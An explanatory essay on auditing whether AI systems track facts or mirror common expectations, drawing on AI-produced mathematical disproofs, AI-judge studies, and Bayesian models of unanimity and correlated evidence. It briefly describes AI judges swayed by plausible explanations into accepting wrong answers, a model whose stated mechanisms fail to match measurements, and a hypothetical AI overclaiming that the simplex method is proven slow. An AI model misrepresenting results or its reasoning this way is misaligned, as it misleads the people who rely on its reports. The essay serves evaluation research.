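Mathematics offers the clearest cases of an expectation that people can test without raters, because a valid proof settles a question whatever anyone thought beforehand. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if someone places $n$ points on a flat surface. A square grid does well. Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, each point far enough from the edge of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$, and shrinking the grid makes that distance equal to one. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than $n$, as

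$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement of points.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that, for some fixed number $\varepsilon$ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs exactly one unit apart. The model replaced the whole numbers behind the grid with richer number systems, which become more complex as the number of points grows. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In their version, $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, so $n^{\varepsilon}$ doesn't reach 2 until $n$ has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits. No computer could store enough points to show this construction's advantage by counting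 pairs.

Most mathematicians who knew the problem seem to have expected the opposite result. Noga Alon calls Erdős's conjecture "the common belief", and when OpenAI announced the disproof, it said the prevailing belief was that square grids were nearly optimal. Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample, because he was "too convinced by a story that turned out to be incorrect". The unit distance conjecture implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances a set of points must have. Other mathematicians had proved the second conjecture, so Gowers expected a proof of the first to follow eventually, though a false statement can also have true consequences.

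Mathematicians were not unanimous, however. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to build a counterexample at a colleague's suggestion. He thought of using number systems of increasing complexity, as the model later did, but found the prospect "very scary" and made no progress. Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Nobody surveyed the field in advance, so the only evidence of what mathematicians expected is published remarks and what people remember. Hindsight usually makes people think they saw a result coming, so they are more credible when they say they didn't.

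The shared expectation also affected what people worked on. Scientific American reports that experts had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into disproving it. Thomas Bloom points out that to find the counterexample, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the AI proof could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but had no particular reason to try.

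The model did not mirror the common belief. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning, says it mostly tried to find a counterexample. He suggests that it may have had good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, or a tendency to attempt constructions. A system that always looks for counterexamples has the same advantage on a false conjecture as the contrarian that always contradicts the common expectation, and one success can't rule out that the model is such a system. Wood adds that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

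People checked this proof, but they judged whether each step followed from the ones before rather than rating how plausible the conclusion sounded. Several accepted a conclusion they had thought unlikely.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The second disproof concerns *polytopes*, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A cube has three dimensions and six sides, and an ant walking along its edges can get from any corner to any other in at most three steps. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that $n - d$ steps are always enough for a polytope with $n$ sides in $d$ dimensions. According to *guessing the truth* (2010), people believed this for a very long time and mostly tried to prove better upper limits on the number of steps. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that needs about 5% more steps than Hirsch's limit.

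Mathematicians turned to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in $n$ and $d$, perhaps a very large one, is always an upper limit. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. On the same day, it released a proof of another conjecture that Kalai had worked on, about patterns in collections of sets.

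Researchers had no clear shared expectation for the disproof to overturn. In *Recent progress on the combinatorial diameter of polytopes and simplicial complexes*, Santos (2013) described the underlying question as "still widely open". Nobody had proved a polynomial limit, but no known shape exceeded Hirsch's original limit by more than 25%. The online collaboration had led to a stronger conjecture, that $(n-1)d$ steps are always enough. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't bet either way. The disproof is excellent evidence about polytopes but a poor test for mirroring, because there was no clear common view for a system to repeat.

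### What a proof checker leaves to people

Huiberts accepted the Hirsch disproof because of the Lean certificate, without reading the proof. That is reasonable, since mathematicians' expectations don't affect the program's check. But the program only checks the theorem it is given, and people still have to decide what the theorem means outside mathematics.

The conjecture matters because of the *simplex method*, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest staff rota that covers every shift. The textbook version walks from corner to corner of a polytope, and the disproof means that no version of this walk can be fast in every case. But Huiberts notes that the smallest polytope in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and that real software doesn't follow the textbook. For example, it often changes the constraints slightly, and she and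 her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such changes can be fast. An AI system might still tell every audience that "AI has proved that the simplex method is slow", and most readers would see no reason to object.

A shared bias can also enter a proof through its assumptions. Suppose a parent who arrives $x$ minutes late gains a benefit $b(x)$ from the extra time and pays a fine of $f$ per minute. The parent chooses $x$ to make $b(x) - fx$ as large as possible, which means staying away until one more minute is worth exactly what it costs:

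$$b'(x) = f$$

If each extra minute is worth less than the last, a higher fine leads to a smaller $x$. A proof checker would correctly accept this argument, because the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But one of those assumptions is that the fine leaves $b$ unchanged. If parents feel less guilty once they are paying, lateness becomes more attractive and $b$ changes too. Checking the proof will not expose this assumption, which is the folk intuition about penalties in mathematical form.

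The same thing can happen when people choose what to measure. If everyone assumes that a fine can only affect punctuality, nobody will record whether teachers start to resign. A tester can reduce this risk by asking several people, including some who work at such centres, to list possible effects before anyone chooses the measures.

### AI judges

A language model can judge explanations with less work than experiments or proofs require, but its verdict is still a rating. Because the model learned from human text and human preferences, it may share people's biases. If an AI system predicts that the fine will reduce lateness and an AI judge agrees, both may have learned the same belief about penalties.

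AI judges can also accept an explanation that contradicts evidence in front of them. In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read both text and images. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question and a proposed answer. It then rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong. The answers stayed the same throughout, and only the accompanying explanation changed. These are the averages for the 14 judges:

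| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification did as much damage as an argument designed to persuade. The judges became less likely to reject any answer, right or wrong, which suggests that they had lowered their standards without getting better or worse at telling the two apart. Cai and colleagues measured these separately:

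$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{wrong}}$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. Using the average shares, $c$ falls from −0.46 with no explanation to −0.84 with a plain justification, while $d'$ rises only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. The study's own judge-by-judge calculation gives much the same result.

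A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this, because accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. It fell so little because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

The content of the explanation affected the judges' verdicts. Vague text unrelated to the question made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after being shown no explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when shown a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when shown the vague text.

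Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. Warning the judges, or having them solve the problem first, helped to a limited extent that varied by model. Stronger judges may do better. The study doesn't test whether judges share people's beliefs about matters such as fines. But it shows that a coherent explanation can influence a judge more than an image does, which is enough reason not to treat an AI judge's approval as unrated evidence.

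A language model can still help produce evidence that people have not rated. The tester can ask it for a program that counts late pick-ups in the day-care records before and after the fine, instead of asking whether an explanation of those records is convincing. Another person can read the program and run it again, and the count won't depend on the model's assumptions about penalties.

### Right outcome, wrong mechanism

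The main objection to comparing explanations with outcomes is that a match confirms what happened but not why. The Haifa records can't show whether parents treated the fine as a price or learned from it that nothing worse would happen to them. Suppose late pickups were 90% likely to rise under either explanation. Seeing the rise then multiplies the odds between the two by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so anyone who was undecided should remain undecided.

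An intervention can separate the two accounts if they predict different results for it. A tester could ask some new centres to announce that late parents will face no consequences, and to introduce a fine only several months later:

| What the centre does | If parents treat the fine as a price | If parents learn that nothing worse will happen |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces a fine | Lateness rises | Lateness rises |
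| Announces that there are no consequences | Little change | Lateness rises |
| Adds a fine several months after the announcement | Lateness rises | No further rise |

If a rise after the announcement is 80% likely under the second account and 20% likely under the first, observing a rise multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 4. Someone who thought the accounts equally likely beforehand should then consider the second 80% likely. Other centres should make no change, so that the tester can rule out causes such as roadworks.

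The result could still be ambiguous. Lateness might rise after the announcement and again after the fine, which would suggest that both accounts are partly true. The announcement might also make parents feel less guilty, since it could sound as if the teachers don't mind. The tester could check for this by measuring guilt separately or trying different wordings.

AI systems sometimes get the right outcome with the wrong explanation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a language model try to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns code into a form a computer can run. The model had to explain why each choice should help. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measured changes only 41% of the time.

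In one case, the model predicted that processing several numbers at once would reduce *cache misses*, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so the speed-up must have come from something else, or partly from noise in the timing. A programmer who knew only that the program was faster would probably have accepted the explanation, because reducing cache misses is a standard way to speed up code.

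The measure counts an explanation as correct if the quantities it names change as predicted, but they can do so by coincidence. Even if cache misses had fallen, something else could have caused both the fall and the speed-up. To test the explanation properly, an engineer would have to change the cache misses while keeping everything else the same. Chacón Sartori estimates that the percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points.

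Judging an explanation by its outcome can also make a correct one look wrong. In a second task, the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network, with direct evidence of what was going wrong. This time, 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its choices helped. In one case, it correctly identified why training had become unstable but chose a remedy that left the network's error 52% higher.

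## Weighing the checks together

### What unanimity is worth

A tester may find, for example, that every audience accepts an explanation and that it has passed a prediction test, but that a few informed people object. To combine these results, the tester must decide how much weight to give each. Agreement is the easiest to overrate, because many audiences look like a lot of evidence.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses a police line-up to show how agreement can become weaker evidence as it grows. In an earlier experiment, witnesses to a staged crime failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time when he was in the line-up. When he was absent, 80% of them picked somebody else. Gunn and colleagues assumed that these picks were random among six people, so a witness would pick an innocent suspect 13.3% of the time.

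They then added a small chance $f$ of a hidden fault, such as a line-up in which only the suspect fits the description. In a faulty line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt after $n$ witnesses all pick the suspect is

$$P_n = \frac{f \cdot 0.9^n + (1-f)\,0.52^n}{2f \cdot 0.9^n + (1-f)\,(0.52^n + 0.133^n)}$$

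At a fault rate of 1%, the probability peaks at 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 59% with ten, so it never reaches 95%. At a rate of one fault in 10,000 line-ups, it peaks at 99.7% with five witnesses and is slightly lower with ten than with three.

The probability of guilt declines because ordinary witnesses are so unreliable. In a fair line-up, all ten witnesses would pick a guilty suspect only 0.14% of the time, compared with 35% in a faulty one. Unanimity is then about 240 times as likely with the fault as without it, which makes even a rare fault the better explanation. A faulty line-up gives no information about guilt, so the probability falls back towards its starting value. That was 50% here, but if it had been 80%, the probability would fall back towards 80%.

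The statistician Andrew Gelman responded with a blog post called *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He didn't believe a news report's claim that a large unanimous group is no more reliable than a random guess. He suspected that the result depended heavily on assuming independence, and he pointed out that the paper has no data on real line-ups.

Both criticisms are fair. The model assumes that witnesses err independently once we know whether the line-up is faulty, and nobody measured the fault rate or the 90%. Gunn and colleagues say that the result depends heavily on how the bias is distributed. For example, if a faulty line-up still contains a little information about guilt, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again. The exact position of the peak therefore means little. But dropping the independence assumption doesn't necessarily make unanimity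 more trustworthy. A reader of Gelman's post noted that one striking feature, such as blond hair, could mislead every witness even if the police did nothing wrong. Shared errors would then be more common than the model assumes.

Witnesses sometimes agree on the wrong person. In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* describes the case of Kirk Bloodsworth, whom an American court convicted of murdering a child in 1984 on the evidence of five eyewitnesses. He was later exonerated.

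Unanimity is not suspicious when the truth is plain enough for everyone to see. Derek Abbott, who worked on the line-up model, gives an example in the University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016): if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, we would expect them all to recognise him. If each witness picks a guilty suspect 99% of the time, ten unanimous witnesses make guilt 99.6% likely even with a 1% fault rate, and further witnesses raise the figure. In this model, confidence falls in the long run only if the fault produces agreement more reliably than the truth does.

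A tester can therefore ask how much dissent to expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate this for independent advisers. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but two or more advisers will dissent 61% of the time. If advisers dissent less than expected, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in ability, they are probably not independent. The amount of dissent doesn't show which side is right, though, because advisers who are each right only 10% of the time split just as often.

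### Ten audiences and one prediction

The line-up model also applies to audiences. Take an explanation that is as likely to be true as false. Normally, each audience accepts it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. There is also a 10% chance of a shared bias that makes every audience accept it either way. The numbers are invented. If $n$ audiences all accept the explanation, the probability that it is true is

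$$P_n = \frac{0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.7^n}{0.2 + 0.9\,(0.7^n + 0.3^n)}$$

| Audiences, all accepting | Probability of truth | If shared bias were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 70% |
| 3 | 77% | 93% |
| 5 | 71% | 99% |
| 10 | 56% | Over 99.9% |

Confidence in the explanation peaks at three audiences. By the tenth, the tester has learned more about the audiences than about the explanation, because the probability that the audiences share a bias has risen from 10% to 89%.

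If one of the ten audiences rejected the explanation, the probability that it is true would rise to 99.9%, because this model assumes the shared bias persuades everyone, so a single rejection rules out the bias. Real biases don't persuade everyone. If the bias persuades each audience 95% of the time, the explanation is 59% likely to be true when all ten audiences accept it and 82% likely when nine do. A single rejection therefore still raises the probability, but by much less than the simple model implies.

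If a true explanation passes a prediction test with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1, passing multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 8. After ten audiences the odds are about 1.25 to 1, so passing the test raises them to about 10 to 1, or 91%. The test alone would have raised the probability from 50% to 89%, so the ten audiences add only two percentage points.

The result also depends much less on the guess about shared bias once the explanation has passed the test:

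| Chance of shared bias | Three audiences | Ten audiences | Ten audiences and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 79% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% | 91% |
| 30% | 63% | 52% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that nobody who shares the bias decides whether the explanation passed the test.

### Checks that overlap

A second test with the same probabilities would multiply the odds by 8 again if it were independent of the first, and raise the probability from 91% to about 99%. But if the two tests share cases, an explanation that passed the first by luck will have the same luck on the shared cases. The correct ratio for the second test takes the first result into account:

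$$\Lambda_2 = \frac{\Pr(\text{passes second} \mid \text{passed first, true})}{\Pr(\text{passes second} \mid \text{passed first, false})}$$

If the second test repeated the first result three times in eight and were otherwise independent, a true explanation that passed the first test would pass the second with probability 0.875, and a false one with probability 0.4375. The ratio of these probabilities would be 2, instead of the 8 for fully independent tests, and a second pass would raise the probability that the explanation is true from 91% to about 95%. If the second test always repeated the first, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 91%.

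Checks that look different may share evidence, and the overlap is easy to miss. A reversal test and a prediction test may both use famous findings that the system has memorised. The teachers who object to an explanation may be the same people who kept the attendance records that contradict it. Before multiplying ratios, the tester should list the cases, people and data behind each check and look for anything that appears more than once.

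Two pieces of evidence can also be stronger together than their separate ratios suggest. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, gives the example of two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Either might be lying, but two liars are unlikely to invent the same story separately. Reports from two teachers in different cities who have never met would support each other in the same way if both said that parents stopped apologising once there was a fine.

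Research on AI judges gives an idea of how much dependence can matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models are now old, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been the people's. Still, the gap is large. The formula also sets a ceiling: as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters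 are worth only about ten.

Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated. The data couldn't show whether the cause was shared training, a tendency to read instructions too literally, or faults in the human labels.

Even without overlap, two careful people can put very different numbers on the same evidence. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) describes a researcher with twelve observations about the collapse of a democracy. Nine favour one explanation, including a revealing secret memo, and three favour its rival. If the memo has a ratio of 50 and every other observation has a ratio of 5 for the side it supports, the combined ratio is 156,250. A more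 cautious colleague who uses 2 for the memo and 1.5 for each of the others gets about 15.

López and colleagues suggest counting the observations on each side instead of grading their strength, then calculating two ratios. One treats both explanations alike, and the other uses the assumptions most favourable to the rival. For nine observations against three, the ratios are 20.7 and 2.7. Counting avoids arguments over strength, but the method still assumes the observations are independent.

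A language model is a poor choice for the final weighing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt another source's error more often when the error matches an answer they already consider likely. If an auditor gives a model all the results and asks for a verdict, the verdict may repeat the shared expectation.

### The case for trusting shared beliefs

These checks may seem too hard on common sense. People in different countries and professions deal with the same world, and one good explanation of their agreement is that they have all noticed the same facts. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that general agreement deserves authority on first principles, "where every man is a competent judge".

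*Consensus Gentium*, by the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), gives a modern version of the argument. Other people may have evidence that we lack, and their beliefs give us indirect access to it. Even when we have all their evidence, we can check our reasoning against their conclusions. If ten people work out a sum separately and all get 138, 138 is very probably right. A belief found everywhere also can't be due to one person's odd history or assumptions.

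Like Boaz Miller, Kelly judges agreement by what best explains it. If nine of the ten copied from the tenth, their answers add no further support. A plausible rival explanation can weaken the support that agreement provides, even before anyone shows it is correct. In the day-care case, one rival explanation is that people relied on the rule that penalties deter.

People may hold this rule because it usually works, in which case the shared expectation would be a good guide to most penalties but not to the exceptions. Shared experience can also mislead everyone in the same way, as when most of the English and Chinese students misjudged the temperature of metal because it felt cold.

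A tester should estimate the chance of shared bias separately for each domain, since neither general trust nor general suspicion is justified. One way is to collect settled questions on which every audience agreed, without choosing them by their outcomes, and count how often the audiences were wrong. If they were wrong on 6 of 60, unanimous answers in that domain are right about 90% of the time, or roughly 80% to 95% allowing for sampling error. For a new question of the same kind, this figure is a better guide than the 56% in the example, which rests on invented numbers. People are more likely to be right about things where they quickly discover their mistakes, such as whether a shop is open on Sundays, than about things where they rarely do, such as what effect a fine had.

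Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, use this approach with panels of three small language models that judge claims without looking anything up. They start with claims known to be false and measure how often all three models accept the same one. They then divide this by the rate expected if the models erred independently:

$$L = \frac{q_{\text{observed}}}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The ratio was 3.1 for claims with altered numbers and 18.1 for claims with swapped names. If each model accepted 20% of false claims, all three would accept the same false claim 0.8% of the time with independent errors and 14.5% of the time with a ratio of 18.1.

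When the models' errors are too closely related, the method requires the panel to check every claim it accepted against a trusted reference. With references, the panel never unanimously accepted a false claim in the main tests. On a control set, the method didn't trigger these checks, which saved looking up references for about 28% of claims and raised the share of false claims accepted by only 0.4 percentage points. Checking only the claims that divide the panel would require fewer checks but would miss every unanimous error. Zhou and Lin don't guarantee that a panel is safe when the method doesn't trigger these checks, and they warn that the estimate needs updating when the claims change.

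### The order of work

An auditor can save money by starting with the cheap checks and stopping once no remaining check could change the verdict. The costs below are rough guesses for a question like the day-care fine:

| Step | Cost | What the result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether people's responses fix the answer | Minutes | If they do, shared opinion is part of the answer |
| Compare audiences | Hours | If the answers differ, tailoring needs attention first |
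| Give the system true and altered records | Hours | If the answer never changes, mirroring becomes more likely |
| Look for existing unrated evidence | Days | A reliable result may settle whether the explanation is true |
| Survey expectations | A week or two, plus payments | If people don't share an expectation, there is nothing to mirror |
| Question informed dissenters | Weeks | Their reasons may suggest a better test |
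| Test predictions on results not yet published | Months | Success on divergent cases is strong evidence of tracking |
| Run an intervention | Months, with willing centres | The result can separate rival causes |

An auditor with a limited budget should prefer a check that shares nothing with the earlier ones. If the auditor has already tried an explanation on ten audiences and run one prediction test, a second prediction test on new cases is far more useful than trying ten more audiences.

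### Three verdicts

The calculations above concern whether an explanation is true. An auditor also has to judge the system that produced it, since a system can mirror an expectation that happens to be right. There are three possible verdicts on the system:

- *It tracks the facts.* It does well on both ordinary and divergent cases, and its account changes when the records change.
- *It mirrors expectation.* It gives the expected answer on most divergent cases, even with records that contradict it, although it reads the same numbers correctly when they have neutral labels.
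- *Undecided.* There are too few divergent cases, the checks conflict, or the errors have no clear relation to what people expect.

Each verdict applies to one version of the system and one domain. The same system may track the facts about medicines but mirror common beliefs about punishment. "Undecided" is a valid verdict, and an auditor who reaches it should report which check would settle the matter and what running that check would take.

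The auditor should set the standard of proof before seeing the results. An auditor could borrow the rule used by López and colleagues, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least 20 on even-handed assumptions and above 1 on those most favourable to the rival. In the earlier test, which needs 15 correct answers on 20 divergent cases, a system that is 80% accurate is about 40 times as likely to pass as one that guesses, so the ratio is about 40. If leaked results gave a mirroring system a 50% chance of passing, the ratio would be 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a pass would still meet both requirements. If leaks made a mirroring system certain to pass, the ratio would be 0.8 and the verdict would have to be undecided.

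### When nobody can observe the outcome

Nobody will ever see the answer to some questions. For example, we can't go back to Haifa in 1998 and find out what each parent was thinking. The best substitute is a similar question with an observable outcome, such as why lateness rises at new centres today, but the auditor has to allow for the differences between the two questions.

In the earlier plan for new centres, a rise in lateness after an announcement that lateness would have no consequences made it 80% likely that parents there had learned that nothing worse would happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Haifa parents acted for the same reason as parents at the new centres, and that otherwise the new results have no bearing on Haifa. The same rise then makes that account only 65% likely for Haifa. An auditor might reasonably conclude that an AI system tracks the facts about fines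 in general, but reach no conclusion about its explanation of the Haifa results.

Some questions have no similar questions whose answers can be checked. Kelly's example is whether most people's belief in God is evidence that God exists. He thinks the best objection is that people mostly acquired the belief from one another, and he calls his discussion "quite inconclusive". In such cases the estimate of shared bias is itself a matter of opinion, and the final probability depends almost entirely on the starting one.

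Sasahara and colleagues restrict their model to questions that have a correct answer, and they note that some questions, such as whether a policy is fair, usually don't. When a question has no correct answer, an auditor can still check the explanation's factual claims and whether it treats a live dispute as settled.
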